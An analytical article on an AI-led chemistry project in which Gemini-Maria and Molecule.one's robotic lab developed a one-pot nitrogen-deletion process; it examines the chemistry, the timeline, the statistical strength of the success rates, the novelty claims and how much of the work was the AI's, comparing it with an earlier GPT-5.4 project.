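Bibenzyl is a poor test of whether the radicals pair correctly because its two halves are the same, so A–A, A–B and B–B are all bibenzyl. If a methyl group is added to the benzaldehyde's ring, the wanted product has a mass of 196.3 and the two mispaired products have masses of 182.3 and 210.3, so a mass spectrometer can tell them apart.

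### Why it is hard to do both in one vessel

Reductive amination needs a reducing agent, which gives electrons away. The reagents in the published nitrogen deletions are oxidising agents, which accept electrons. If both are in the same vessel, they tend to react with each other before either has reacted as intended. A chemist who isolates the secondary amine avoids this problem, because isolation removes the reducing agent before the deletion begins.

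Adding the reagents one after the other helps only if the first is used up before the second is added. Each borohydride ion carries four hydrides, and reducing an imine molecule takes only one of them. If a chemist adds one borohydride ion per imine molecule, up to three hydrides may be left over for each molecule of secondary amine. The leftover hydride could then consume all of the deletion reagent, even if the chemist adds a modest excess of 1.5 molecules per molecule of amine.

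Adding acid is one standard way to destroy borohydride, but it would also put a hydrogen ion on the secondary amine's lone pair, which has to be free to attack the deletion reagent. The chemist could then add a base to remove the hydrogen ion, but this would leave more salt in the vessel and introduce another ingredient that might interfere. Such fixes are often possible, and working out a one-pot process largely consists of finding a set of them that don't cause new problems.

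Leftover starting amine is a separate problem. Levin's group also found in 2021 that anomeric amides react with primary amines, replacing the nitrogen with a hydrogen. In the worked example, this turns benzylamine into toluene. Each molecule of leftover benzylamine that reacts this way uses up a molecule of reagent, and the benzylamine can no longer become part of the product. Extra aldehyde would leave less of the amine behind, but would make the unwanted tertiary amine more likely.

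The solvent also has to suit both steps. Chemists often run borohydride reductions in alcohols such as methanol, which may not be the best choice for the nitrogen deletion. In a two-step synthesis they would change the solvent between steps, but in a single vessel they have to use one that works acceptably for both, or evaporate the first and add another, which is awkward in a plate of tiny wells.

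This gets harder as the range of substrates grows. With a single pair, the chemist can adjust the amounts until very little of anything is left over. When a plate holds many pairs and every well gets the same recipe, a fast-reacting aldehyde might use up 95 percent of its amine and a slow one only 60 percent. The well with the slow aldehyde would contain eight times as much leftover amine, along with more unused reducing agent. If that well fails, the pair may be unsuitable for the chemistry, or it may have needed more time before the deletion reagent went in.

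Chemists can use general principles to predict obvious incompatibilities, such as the one between a strong reducing agent and a strong oxidising agent. They usually discover less obvious ones, like the one in the project's first large round, when an experiment fails.

### What was known and what the project added

Chemists have used reductive amination for about a century, and several groups had published nitrogen deletions by the end of 2021. Combining them isn't a new idea either. Levin's group pointed out in its 2021 paper that nitrogen deletion turns the routine methods for making amines into methods for making carbon–carbon bonds, and reductive amination is one of the most routine. In 2023 Levin, Oleksandr Grygorenko and other chemists published work on using nitrogen deletion to make libraries, large sets of related compounds for testing.

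A well-read chemist given Gemini-Maria's brief could therefore have made much the same proposal. This makes the AI's proposal somewhat less original, though choosing two known steps was sensible for a month-long project.

The project's contribution is a set of conditions under which both steps work in the same vessel on a range of substrates. This is a useful addition if it holds up. A chemist who wants 200 compounds can use robots to run the one-pot process on plates, while the two-step version would require purifying 200 intermediates. For a chemist who needs only one compound, the one-pot process saves perhaps an afternoon's work.

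Molecule.one has made different claims about how large an advance this is. A post from October 15, midway through the project, has "a New Reaction Class in Organic Chemistry" in its title. The company now describes G-M1-001-RA as "a new one-pot chemical process", which is more modest and fits the chemistry better. A new class of reaction would ordinarily involve a change in bonding that hadn't been achieved before, but chemists had already achieved both changes in this reaction.

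Even the more modest claim is difficult to check. Chemists often skip the purification between two steps without drawing attention to it, so an earlier one-pot version could be a single line in the experimental section of a paper about something else. If one were found, G-M1-001-RA would still be useful, but the project's contribution would be limited to better conditions and a wider scope. Most of the new scaffolds, or molecular frameworks, are missing from two large commercial catalogues, according to *Google DeepMind and Molecule.one develop new chemical process with AI*, but this does not show that the reaction is new, because a known reaction can also make molecules that nobody has listed.

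## The 31 days, from open brief to working reaction

Molecule.one and Google DeepMind wanted to see whether an AI system could both propose a research project and carry it out. According to Сизов, scientists had supplied the starting idea in two AI-run laboratories from 2023. This time the staff asked the system for the idea, which had to be valuable to science or industry.

| Date | Event | Who acted |
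|---|---|---|
| October 2 | Open brief, with hints | Staff |
| By October 5 | Idea and detailed plan | Gemini-Maria |
| October 12 | Layout of 384 experiments | Maria AI |
| October 12–14 | Changes to the layout | Chemists |
| October 14 | First large round | Maria Lab |
| October 20 | Analysis of the first round | Maria AI |
| After the analysis | Tests that found the incompatible ingredients | Chemists |
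| After the tests | Several experiments of their own | Chemists |
| Late October | Instruction to replace one ingredient | Chemists |
| Late October | Plan for a second round | Gemini-Maria and chemists |
| Late October | 96 experiments, 37 successful | Maria Lab |
| By November 1 | Seven more experiments, six successful | Maria Lab |

### The brief and the idea

The brief left the choice of reaction open, but the hints narrowed the search considerably. The easiest way to get a new one-pot process is to combine known reactions. The suggestion to consider promising new reagents points towards recent papers, where the nitrogen-deletion reagents of 2021 are among the better-known examples, so a search could find them without anyone mentioning nitrogen deletion. But many other recent reagents would also have fitted the brief, including some that insert an atom into a ring, so the hints don't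 fully explain the choice.

According to Sizov, Gemini-Maria's idea was to use nitrogen deletion to join two common building blocks, amines and aldehydes. This is much easier to test than editing complicated finished molecules, because a robot can combine amines and aldehydes by the hundred, while chemists would first have to make or buy the finished molecules.

The staff had asked for several ideas, but Сизов describes only the one that reached the laboratory. He credits Gemini-Maria with the decision to pursue it. If chemists reviewed a shortlist first, as they did in the GPT-5.4 project, they deserve some of the credit for the choice.

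### The first 384 experiments

A week passed between the plan and the plate layout. Some of that time probably went to getting the compounds and checking the plan against the papers it cited, some of which the AI had misread.

On October 12, Maria AI laid out the 384 experiments in half an hour. Each one tested two substrates, and the combinations varied across the round. Such a round could, for example, pair each of 16 amines with each of 24 aldehydes. If an amine failed with all 24 aldehydes, the amine itself would be the likely problem. Maria AI may have used a different arrangement.

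Since a mistake in a shared recipe repeats in every well, a more cautious design would have tested fewer pairs under more recipes. For example, 48 pairs under eight recipes also make 384 experiments. If the incompatible ingredients had appeared together in four of those recipes, the reaction could still have worked in the other half of the wells. However, this design would have provided less information about the reaction's scope.

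Skipping a small trial and going straight to the full round was a reasonable risk, though more variety in the recipe would have improved the odds. A dozen wells containing one easy pair of substrates would probably have shown that something was wrong, but the first round took eight days from layout to analysis. A trial that took as long would have used a quarter of the month to save a few hundred tiny reactions.

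The chemists adjusted Maria AI's layout but missed the incompatibility. This was the last chance to catch it before the robots started.

Maria Lab ran the reactions on October 14, and Maria AI analysed the results six days later. At the laboratory's stated capacity of 12,000 experiments a week, 384 experiments would take five to six hours. Even if the reactions ran overnight, the robots and instruments can't account for most of the delay.

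Molecule.one's October 15 post about a new reaction class came out during this wait, when the reaction was still a hope.

### Finding the incompatible ingredients

Some wells contained promising intermediates, but the nitrogen was still there. The first half of the process had therefore worked on at least some pairs, but the deletion had failed.

This pattern has several possible explanations. The deletion reagent might have been unsuitable for these substrates, so the project would need a different reagent or idea. Or something else in the well might have destroyed the reagent or stopped it from working, and the idea could still be sound. The chemists had to find out which before they could plan another round.

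They tested the products and traced the failure to two incompatible starting ingredients, both present in nearly every well. Сизов doesn't name the two. They could be the reducing agent and the deletion reagent, but chemists would normally check for such an obvious incompatibility in advance.

Both the chemists and the AI could more easily have missed a less obvious pair. Suppose the first half of a process uses four ingredients, counting the substrates and the solvent, and the second half adds three more. Seven ingredients make 21 pairs, 12 of which combine an ingredient from the first half with one from the second. When chemists publish the two halves as separate reactions and purify the compound in between, the ingredients in those 12 pairs are never in the same flask, so the papers provide little evidence about whether they are compatible. By-products add more combinations.

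The automated analysis may also have been poorly suited to finding the cause. Two ingredients that react with each other often leave a by-product containing pieces of both, which a chemist can identify. Software that checks each well for the planned product and its intermediates could miss it. If the same compound appeared in almost every well, it would also be easy to mistake for background.

One of the experiments that Gemini-Maria had designed worked, and it didn't contain the troublesome ingredient. Suppose ten of the 384 wells lacked this ingredient. If the ingredient made no difference, a single success would fall in one of those ten wells only about 3 percent of the time. The fewer such wells there were, the stronger the evidence that the ingredient mattered. But a single positive result can also come from a contaminated sample or a misread peak, so it needed checking.

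The successful well also means that Gemini-Maria's plan varied the recipe, whether as a deliberate comparison or for an unrelated reason. That well gave the project one working example to build on after an otherwise failed round.

### The second round

The chemists next ran several experiments themselves. A few flasks can test a diagnosis without another full plate. A chemist can also take samples from a flask during the reaction and watch for bubbles of nitrogen gas. A well on a plate holds too little liquid for much of this.

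They then used Gemini-Maria to plan another automated round and told it to replace the troublesome ingredient. Replacing one of the two was enough to separate them, but the substitute had to do the same job without causing a new problem. In the seven-ingredient example, one replacement creates six new pairs, any of which could be incompatible.

In the second round, 37 of the 96 experiments worked, a success rate of 39 percent. The first round had produced one success in 384 experiments. At that rate, the chemists would have expected none in 96.

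Most of the improvement probably came from replacing the ingredient, since the incompatibility had affected nearly the whole first round. But the team also adjusted other conditions, so the comparison can't show how much each change contributed. To separate the effects, they would have had to repeat some of the original experiments with only that ingredient changed. With less than two weeks left, it made sense to change everything that looked likely to help.

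Сизов counts an experiment as a success if it achieved the desired change, but he gives no minimum yield, so it is unclear how useful the 37 successes in the 96 wells are. Molecule.one's earlier test on Suzuki couplings counted any yield above 10 percent as a success. That is enough to show that a reaction works, but it may be too low for a chemist who needs a reasonable amount of the product. A stricter cut-off could leave far fewer successes.

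### The last experiments

In one of the last runs, Maria Lab carried out seven one-pot experiments, and six achieved the desired change. This 86 percent success rate is comparable to the earlier 39 percent only if the seven experiments were as varied as the 96. By then, the chemists knew which pairs had worked and could have chosen the seven from among them. In that case, six successes would mainly show that the results were repeatable, whereas six successes with new pairs would be better evidence of the reaction's scope.

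The first round took eight days from layout to analysis, which left 12 days until November 1. If the second round had also taken eight days, only four would have been left for the diagnosis, the chemists' own experiments and the last runs. The team must have worked faster towards the end or done some of these jobs in parallel.

The final results were ready by November 1. According to Сизов, they showed that the reaction worked with a wide range of starting compounds.

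## How strong the evidence is for the reaction's range, novelty and usefulness

In Сизов's account, the claim that the reaction has a wide range rests on two success rates from the automated laboratory, 37 of 96 experiments (39 percent) and six of seven (86 percent). He doesn't say how many different amines and aldehydes the experiments used, though that number matters more for judging the reaction's range than either percentage.

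### What the counts allow

Chance affects both percentages, the second much more than the first. Suppose the reaction works on a fixed share p of all amine–aldehyde pairs. A chemist picks n pairs at random and finds that a share s of them succeed. In about 95 percent of such trials,

|s − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

The values of p that satisfy this for the observed s form a 95 percent interval, called a Wilson interval. It runs from 29 to 49 percent for 37 of 96, and from 49 to 97 percent for six of seven. A common shortcut replaces p with s under the square root, but for six of seven it gives an impossible range of 60 to 112 percent.

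Six successes in seven experiments is compatible with a reaction that fails about half the time. The seven experiments were one of the last runs. If the true success rate were 60 percent, a single run of seven would give six or more successes about 16 percent of the time, but at least one of four such runs would do so about half the time. The result is therefore weaker evidence of a high success rate if the companies picked out their best run.

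The interval for the larger round is narrower, but it is calculated as if the 96 experiments were independent, and wells on a plate usually share ingredients. If the round paired eight amines with 12 aldehydes, the 37 successes could come from three amines that worked with every aldehyde, plus one success from another amine, or from all eight amines, each working with four or five aldehydes. The percentage is the same, but in the first case five of the eight amines fail with all or nearly all of the aldehydes.

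Statisticians allow for this by dividing n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Here m is the number of wells that share an amine, and ρ measures how alike their results are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With 12 wells per amine and a ρ of 0.3, the 96 wells provide about as much information as 22 independent ones. The interval then widens to 21–59 percent, and the shared aldehydes would widen it further.

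Some of the wells may not have tested the reaction's range, because the team was still adjusting the conditions. A second well with the same pair of compounds under different conditions doesn't add to the list of usable compounds.

### Why the choice of compounds matters

Even a corrected interval describes only pairs like the ones on the plate, because chemists don't choose substrates at random. They pick compounds that are in stock, dissolve well and seem likely to react, and they may add a few difficult ones to see where the reaction stops working.

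Suppose G-M1-001-RA works on 60 percent of the pairs that give a benzylic radical, which the published deletions favour, and on 5 percent of the others. A plate with 60 favourable pairs and 36 unfavourable ones would then give about 38 successes, almost exactly what the team saw. If only a quarter of the pairs a drug company cares about were favourable, the reaction would work on about 19 percent of all its pairs, well below the interval's lower end of 29 percent. The original measurement would still be correct, because the difference would come from the company's mix of compounds.

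The choice of compounds can also make a reaction look worse than it is. Souza's work on nickel couplings used active learning, in which a model helps choose the experiments expected to improve its predictions most. The outcomes of these experiments are often the hardest to predict, so their success rate may be lower than that of an ordinary set. If Gemini-Maria chose pairs for the second round partly for the information they would provide, 39 percent could underestimate the reaction's success rate on an ordinary set.

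Using one recipe for many pairs, as Souza's study also did, has a similar effect, because some of the pairs that failed might work under another recipe. A chemist who needs one important molecule may be discouraged by a failure on such a plate but can still try other conditions. The success rate under one recipe matters most to a group that makes hundreds of compounds at a time, because adjusting the conditions for each pair would remove most of the benefit of using a plate.

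A grid of yields, with amines along one side and aldehydes along the other, is the most informative way to present the reaction's range. It shows whether the failures are limited to a few compounds, extend across a whole class such as amines on plain carbon chains, or follow no obvious pattern.

### How NMR confirms a structure

A reaction on a plate usually counts as successful if the instruments find a compound of the right mass. *Artificial intelligence evaluates chemical spectra in minutes*, a news report about software from the University of Jena, Helmholtz-Zentrum Berlin and Zakodium, calls identifying a reaction's product a central task of chemistry and says that complex and new compounds need particular care. Chemists usually identify products by nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR).

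The nucleus of a hydrogen atom behaves like a tiny magnet. A chemist dissolves the purified product, puts the solution in a strong magnetic field and sends in radio waves. Each nucleus absorbs at a frequency that depends slightly on the electrons around it, so hydrogens in different parts of the molecule give separate signals. Chemists record the position of a signal in parts per million (ppm). The area under the signal is proportional to the number of hydrogens that produce it, and hydrogens on neighbouring carbons can split it into several lines.

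The pair from the worked example shows what this adds to a mass reading. The table leaves out the hydrogen on nitrogen and the benzene-ring hydrogens, which look similar in all three compounds.

| Compound | Mass | Remaining hydrogen signals |
|---|---|---|
| Dibenzylamine, before the deletion | 197.3 | Four hydrogens near 3.8 ppm |
| Bibenzyl, the wanted product | 182.3 | Four hydrogens near 2.9 ppm |
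| 1,1-Diphenylethane, an isomer of bibenzyl | 182.3 | One near 4.1 ppm in four lines, three near 1.6 ppm in two lines |

Nitrogen pulls electrons away from the carbons next to it, which moves the signal of their hydrogens to 3.8 ppm. Removing the nitrogen moves the signal to 2.9 ppm. In 1,1-diphenylethane, both rings are attached to the same carbon, which gives a different set of signals.

A well on a plate rarely holds enough clean material for this. The 100-microliter well in the earlier example could produce at most 1.8 milligrams of bibenzyl. At a 10 percent yield, it would contain 0.18 milligrams, mixed with leftover reagents. Chemists therefore have to repeat the reaction on a larger scale. Software can help interpret the spectrum in minutes, so purifying the product usually takes longer.

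*Google DeepMind and Molecule.one develop new chemical process with AI* lists NMR among its keywords, so the team presumably used it on at least some of the products. The strength of that evidence depends on how many they checked. Suppose the chemists isolated ten of the 37 products, picked at random, and all ten had the right structure. If eight of the 37 were wrong, this would still happen about 6 percent of the time, so ten confirmations could not quite rule out eight errors.

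Ten isolated products would be more convincing than this calculation suggests, because the reactions in all the wells rely on the same mechanism. If the bond forms in the right place in ten varied products, it probably does in most of the others. But chemists tend to isolate the products with the strongest signals, which makes the sample less representative.

### Plate readings and weighed products

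The larger reaction also gives an isolated yield, which chemists calculate from the weight of the purified product. This is often lower than the yield in the flask because some product is lost during purification, but it is much more reliable than a plate reading, which depends on how strongly a compound absorbs light. Some laboratories reduce this problem with a detector that converts every compound to methane before measuring it, so the signal depends on the number of carbon atoms and hardly at all on their arrangement.

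For comparison, OpenAI's *A near-autonomous AI chemist improves a challenging reaction in medicinal chemistry* (2026) reports that, in Molecule.one's previous project, an additive raised the yield of the Chan–Lam coupling for over 80 percent of the substrates tested. A photograph in R&D World shows that when chemists repeated representative reactions by hand, they included runs with the oxidant TEMPO and baseline runs without an oxidant.

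Errors in the plate readings mattered less in that project because it compared the same product with and without an additive. If the instruments overestimated a product by a factor of two, they did so in both wells, and the measured improvement was still correct. For G-M1-001-RA, chemists want to know the yield itself, and the same error would turn a true yield of 20 percent into a reported 40 percent. Isolated yields therefore matter more here than they did in June.

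A few isolated yields would help, especially if they covered both easy and difficult pairs. If they agreed with the plate readings, the readings for the other pairs would be more credible. Yields can also rise on a larger scale, because a flask is easier to stir and keep free of air than a small well.

### What the catalogue search shows about novelty

*Gemini e laboratório robótico descobrem nova reação química em apenas 31 dias* (Fraga, 2026) describes the result as a new chemical reaction. The catalogue search that the companies cite concerns the novelty of the products, not of the reaction. Most products had no exact match in Enamine REAL or Freedom Space 5.0, two very large catalogues of compounds that customers can order.

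Both catalogues consist mostly of molecules that nobody has made. Enamine, which sells building blocks and makes compounds to order, created REAL, a list of billions of molecules, by using software to combine building blocks according to reactions its chemists know how to run. Dmytro Radchenko, the company's head of parallel chemistry, says REAL's value lies in its "immediate chemical accessibility", meaning that customers can expect to get what they order. Freedom Space, from the supplier Chemspace, works in a similar way.

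A molecule can be missing from such a list because the supplier does not offer a suitable reaction, does not stock one of the building blocks, or removed the molecule for looking too heavy or too greasy for a drug. Only the first reason could indicate new chemistry, and even then the reaction may be well known but too awkward to run thousands of times.

The search also requires an exact match, so it doesn't count a molecule that differs from the product by a single methyl group. Chemists often put the number of possible drug-like molecules at around 10^60, though some estimates are much lower, including one of 10^23. Even if the lower figure is right, a catalogue of a hundred billion (10^11) molecules would contain only one in a trillion of them. Products made from common amines and aldehydes are much more likely to be listed than random molecules, but most could still be missing, and their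 absence would be weak evidence about the reaction.

The team could make the search more informative by adding a control, the secondary amines that the same pairs give before the nitrogen is removed. Reductive amination is a standard reaction for suppliers, so many of these amines should be listed. If the catalogues contained most of the amines but few of the products without nitrogen, the likely explanation would be that suppliers lack the nitrogen-removal step, and G-M1-001-RA would give chemists access to compounds that the suppliers' usual reactions don't.

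The strength of the result also depends on whether the team searched the catalogue for scaffolds or whole products. The headline on chemeurope.com refers to scaffolds, which normally means a molecule's rings and the chains between them, without the side groups. A missing scaffold is a much stronger result than one missing compound, because it means the catalogue contains no molecule built on that scaffold. But the simplest scaffold this process could make, two benzene rings joined by two carbons, is very common, so the result is easier to believe if "scaffold" here means the whole product.

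The reaction gives Molecule.one more compounds to sell, even if other chemists could have made them all, because most of the reaction's products are missing from the big catalogues. According to igneousbio, the company sells compounds that customers can't get from large suppliers such as Enamine and WuXi, at lower prices than a contract laboratory would typically charge for a custom order.

To show that the reaction itself is new, the team would have to search records of reactions instead of lists of products. Databases such as CAS's let a chemist search for reactions in which an amine and an aldehyde form a carbon–carbon bond and the nitrogen is lost. Such a search could still miss an earlier one-pot version if the database had recorded its steps separately.

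### Comparison with established routes

Drug makers already have other ways to make the kind of link that the reaction creates. The cancer drug pemetrexed, for example, has a two-carbon chain between its ring systems, as bibenzyl does. US regulators approved the drug in 2004, so manufacturers have been making this link in bulk for more than two decades.

The next table compares routes to bibenzyl. The last row shows how the new process would apply to bibenzyl and isn't a result from the project.

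| Route | Starting compounds | Separate steps | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wittig reaction, then hydrogen | Benzyl bromide and benzaldehyde | 3 | A lot of phosphorus waste |
| Sonogashira coupling, then hydrogen | Iodobenzene and phenylacetylene | 2 | Needs palladium, and hydrogen can change other groups |
| Reductive amination, purification, nitrogen deletion | Benzylamine and benzaldehyde | 2 | Purification of every intermediate |
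| G-M1-001-RA | Benzylamine and benzaldehyde | 1 | All the ingredients must tolerate each other |

The Wittig reaction is the textbook route described earlier, which uses a phosphorus compound. The Sonogashira coupling joins the two rings through a carbon–carbon triple bond, which hydrogen then turns into a single bond. Both routes use cheap starting compounds and work on a large scale, so chemists don't need a new reaction to make bibenzyl. G-M1-001-RA becomes attractive when a chemist already has the right amine but would have to make the corresponding bromide or alkyne (a compound with a carbon–carbon triple bond).

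The reaction saves steps but may not save materials. For every 182 grams of bibenzyl, the Wittig route leaves 278 grams of triphenylphosphine oxide, a waste product that is often tedious to remove. The nitrogen-deletion reagent that Levin's group published in 2021 has a molecular mass of about 395. If a chemist uses 1.5 molecules of it for each molecule of amine, making the same 182 grams takes at least 593 grams of reagent. A one-pot process with a similar reagent would save labour and solvent but would still use more than three times the product's weight in reagent.

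Labour is usually the larger cost when a chemist needs a few milligrams of each of 200 compounds. In manufacturing, where a company makes tonnes of one compound, materials and safety matter more, and a two-step route with cheap reagents is often the better choice. Molecule.one advertises Maria for both drug discovery and manufacturing, but the evidence for this reaction is much more relevant to discovery.

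Scaling up would also raise practical problems. The published deletions release one molecule of nitrogen gas for each molecule of product, so making a kilogram of bibenzyl would release about 130 liters of gas, along with a good deal of heat. Neither matters in a tiny well, but engineers in a factory would have to add the reagent slowly and vent the vessel. Compounds closely related to Levin's reagent cause mutations in bacteria, so a drug maker using the reagent would have to prove that none was left in the final product. A different reagent might avoid this problem but could have others.

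The most likely early users are therefore groups that make compound libraries, which Souza identifies as quick adopters of earlier carbon–carbon reactions. At a 39 percent success rate, these groups must attempt about 2.6 reactions for each compound they deliver, compared with 1.25 at 80 percent, which is roughly the rate that suppliers of made-to-order compounds tend to advertise.

Better predictions could narrow this gap, because a library maker could skip the pairs that are likely to fail. Maria AI's models predicted outcomes well for Suzuki couplings, but they had a large set of earlier reactions to learn from. There is much less data for G-M1-001-RA. The 384 wells of the first round add little, since almost all failed for a reason unrelated to the substrates. That leaves roughly a hundred informative experiments, which is enough to notice a class of amines that reacts poorly but probably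 too few to predict individual pairs reliably.

### Checks by other chemists

Sizov quotes Molecule.one's founders and the team's paper, but no chemist from outside the project. The criticisms he reports come from the team itself and are about misread papers and the missed incompatibility. These concern how the AI worked, not the range of the reaction or the value of its products.

Replicating the reaction would be fairly cheap compared with most science. Another laboratory would need common amines and aldehydes, the published recipe, and a few weeks of a chemist's time to purify the products and record their NMR spectra. Repeating only the team's best examples would show that the reaction is real but add little evidence about its range.

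In a more useful test, the outside chemists would draw 20 pairs at random from a supplier's list of primary amines and aldehydes before running any reactions, then report every result. If eight pairs worked, the 95 percent interval for the success rate would be 22 to 61 percent. This is wider than the interval from the 96 wells, but it would apply to the compounds that other chemists can buy.

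## How much the AI did, compared with earlier AI-run laboratories

The table divides research into eight tasks to help judge how much of the finding was the AI's work. It shows who did each task in the Gemini project and in OAI-M1-03, which Molecule.one and OpenAI announced in June 2026. GPT-5.4 had roughly the same role in OAI-M1-03 as Gemini had in October.

| Task | Gemini project | OAI-M1-03 |
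|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | Staff | Chemists chose the type of reaction, GPT-5.4 the difficult substrates |
| The idea | Gemini-Maria, with hints | GPT-5.4, with steering |
| Design | Maria AI, with changes by chemists | Maria AI, with slight corrections by chemists |
| Handling | Maria Lab, plus several experiments by chemists | Maria Lab, with people preparing supplies |
| Analysis | Maria AI | Maria AI and GPT-5.4 |
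| Finding faults | Chemists | Chemists, who caught a doubtful solvent in advance |
| Checking | Chemists, at least in part | Chemists, who repeated reactions by hand |
| Writing | The team; the AI's share is unclear | The team; the AI's share is unclear |

Counting the rows would be misleading, because some of these tasks decided whether the project succeeded and others mostly took up time.

### The question and the idea

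The staff decided that the result should be a new and valuable reaction that runs in one vessel. News reports disagree about what they left for the AI to decide. Сизов reports that Gemini-Maria came up with the plan to remove a nitrogen atom and join two common building blocks. According to *ИИ спланировал 384 химических эксперимента за 30 минут*, a Russian-language report on the Ukrainian site kv.com.ua, the system received that plan as its assignment.

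If the staff did specify the nitrogen removal, the AI's part in the idea was only to choose substrates and reagents for a combination that Levin's group had more or less described in 2021. Сизов's version is more likely because it derives from TechCrunch, which interviewed the founders and quoted the preprint. The kv.com.ua report came through another news outlet and may have merged the brief with the AI's answer.

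Molecule.one now writes that Gemini 4 and Maria "conceived and validated" the process. "Conceived" is fair if Sizov is right, but "validated" somewhat overstates their role, since the chemists tested the products of the first round and ran their own experiments before the second.

### The routine work

The AI did its largest share of the work in the middle of the project. A chemist with a spreadsheet might need a day or two to plan 384 wells and calculate the volumes, work that took Maria AI half an hour. Going through the wells' instrument readings by hand could easily take a week.

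These savings are mostly in labour. Maria AI's analysis arrived six days after the robots ran the reactions. A chemist working by hand might have finished in about the same time, but would have done little else that week. Сизов similarly says that the project would have failed without people, but that the AI took over a large part of their work.

The chemists also reviewed the plate designs in both projects, which seems to have helped but did not reliably catch incompatible ingredients. OpenAI reports that the chemists' largest correction in the June project was to rule out the solvent dimethyl sulfoxide (DMSO), which they feared would react with some of the stronger oxidants on the plate. In October they missed a problem of the same kind, and it ruined the first round.

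### The faults the team admits

The team reports two main faults in the AI's work: it missed the incompatibility, and it hallucinated what papers said. A misread paper is harder to catch than an invented one, which a search for the title would expose.

This could damage a one-pot project. In a hypothetical case, a model cites a real paper as evidence that a deletion reagent works after a borohydride reduction. The paper describes both steps, but the chemists purified the amine between them, so it doesn't show that the reagent works without purification, as a one-pot reaction requires.

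Such errors add up over a long plan. If a plan depends on 20 claims from the literature and each has a 95 percent chance of being right, the chance that all 20 are right is 36 percent. A checker that caught four out of five errors would raise that chance to about 82 percent.

According to Sizov, the team thinks that more computing power would fix some of the shortcomings, and that the agentic methods also need work. To catch misread papers, the extra computing power could run a second model that checks every claim against its source passage. This helps most when the errors are random. If a passage is ambiguous, or the model can see only the abstract, a second reading may well repeat the mistake.

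Computing power would probably help less with incompatible ingredients, because so little has been published about them. A model that flags eight of the 21 pairs in a seven-ingredient recipe only narrows the search. It may be better to test every pair. Testing all 21 twice takes 42 wells, less than half of a small plate. An agent that did this before every new one-pot recipe would not need to predict which pairs are incompatible, although the test would miss problems that appear only when three or more ingredients are present.

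### Does "near-autonomous" fit?

The companies say they invented and confirmed the process "near-autonomously", a word that appears in quotation marks in *Google DeepMind and Molecule.one develop new chemical process with AI*. OpenAI had described the June project as "near-autonomous" rather than "fully autonomous" because chemists "still made important decisions throughout the process".

The word is defensible as a description of labour. The AI searched the literature, wrote the plan, laid out the plates and read the results, and robots ran nearly all the reactions. Chemists would normally spend most of a month's working hours on these jobs.

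The AI's share of the decisions is a poor measure of how much the project depended on people. Suppose a project needs ten good decisions and fails if any of them is bad. An AI that gets nine right has done 90 percent of the deciding, but the project still fails. The Gemini project was in roughly this position on October 20, when one of 384 experiments had succeeded and the AI had no explanation for the rest. The chemists explained the failures and told the AI what to change.

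Gemini-Maria might have found the fault without the chemists. The one successful experiment lacked the troublesome ingredient, and a model comparing that well with the others could have noticed this. But it could also have concluded that the deletion reagent was unsuitable and spent the second round on a different one. Сизов doesn't mention any attempt to let the AI find the fault before the chemists did.

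A count of the hours chemists spent on each task would describe how much the AI did more usefully than any adjective, and it would let readers compare projects. If this project needed 200 hours of chemists' time and the next one needed 40, that would be progress.

### What people did in the June project

The Chan–Lam coupling uses copper to join a compound containing nitrogen to a boronic acid, which has a carbon atom attached to boron. It works badly when the nitrogen compound is a primary sulfonamide, whose nitrogen is attached to two hydrogen atoms and a sulfur atom. Sulfonamides are common in medicines, including cancer drugs and antimicrobials, so chemists would like the coupling to work on them.

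GPT-5.4 proposed adding a mild oxidant such as TEMPO, a stable compound with an unpaired electron. According to R&D World, TEMPO suppressed a side reaction that destroys the boronic acid before the new bond forms. OpenAI reports that the mean yield rose from 16.6 to 25.2 percent, and that yields improved for 88 percent of the boronic acids and 83 percent of the sulfonamides.

A mean yield of 25 percent is still low. The share of reactions yielding more than 30 percent is a better measure of the benefit, and it rose from 15.6 to 37.5 percent. A chemist who needs a yield above 30 percent would have to attempt about 6.4 reactions for each success under the old conditions and 2.7 under the new ones.

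Chemists then repeated the reactions of 14 pairs of substrates by hand on a larger scale. The yield rose for 11 pairs and more than doubled for eight. If TEMPO had no effect and each yield was equally likely to rise or fall, 11 or more would rise only about 3 percent of the time. The hand-run reactions therefore support the plate readings fairly well, but 14 pairs are too few to show much about which substrates benefit most.

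People influenced the idea at several stages. Jastrzębski, who led the project at Molecule.one, writes that the chemists asked GPT-5.4 whether a particular broad strategy could improve a particular class of reaction. They steered the model again after each phase and chose four of its thousands of proposals for the laboratory.

GPT-5.4 arrived at TEMPO indirectly, as the published 9,574-word summary of its reasoning shows. It started with an idea about greener solvents, which turned into a question about how the reaction works. The chemists then asked it to keep the same range of substrates but explore different reaction conditions. The model suggested TEMPO as a probe, because chemists commonly add it to find out whether a reaction involves radicals, and described an improvement in yield as doubtful.

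The project ran 10,080 reactions over two cycles, which left room to test ten oxidants, including ones the model considered unpromising. Jastrzębski thinks that with fewer experiments the model would probably have given TEMPO a low priority and missed the effect. GPT-5.4 deserves credit for putting TEMPO on the list, but it didn't predict how well TEMPO would work.

Molecule.one claims on its home page that GPT-5.4 and Maria AI "picked the research area". That is true only if "area" means primary sulfonamides, since the chemists' prompts had already named the class of reaction. OpenAI is more careful in its account. It lists the chemists' contributions, including help with reagents and basic laboratory work, and states that the result doesn't show that AI can run a chemistry research program by itself.

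### Improving a reaction and devising one

In the June project, the reaction already worked, though poorly. Every well with an additive could be compared with a well without one, and testing a useless additive wasted little. Even if nine of the ten oxidants did nothing, an improvement from the tenth would still be noticeable.

A new process gives no such feedback until every part of it works. If a recipe has four parts and the planner has a 70 percent chance of getting each right, the chance of getting all four right is 24 percent. In the other 76 percent of cases, the plate shows no product, and the planner may have little idea which part to change. The first round of the Gemini project gave somewhat more feedback, because the intermediates showed that the first half of the process had worked.

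Good diagnosis therefore matters more than a large number of wells when devising a reaction. The Gemini project used about a twentieth as many automated reactions as the June project, and a few tests by chemists advanced it more than the first 384 wells did.

The two projects differ less in originality. G-M1-001-RA combines two known reactions in a way that chemists had already suggested. TEMPO was also a familiar compound, but chemists had not thought of it as a general way to raise Chan–Lam yields, and four outside experts who reviewed the June preprint judged the finding to be new. The June idea was arguably more surprising, even though it only improved an existing reaction.

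Labels such as "new reaction" are used loosely. Tim Cernak, a medicinal chemist at the University of Michigan whom OpenAI quotes, used that term for the June result, although it concerns the Chan–Lam coupling, which chemists have used since the late 1990s.

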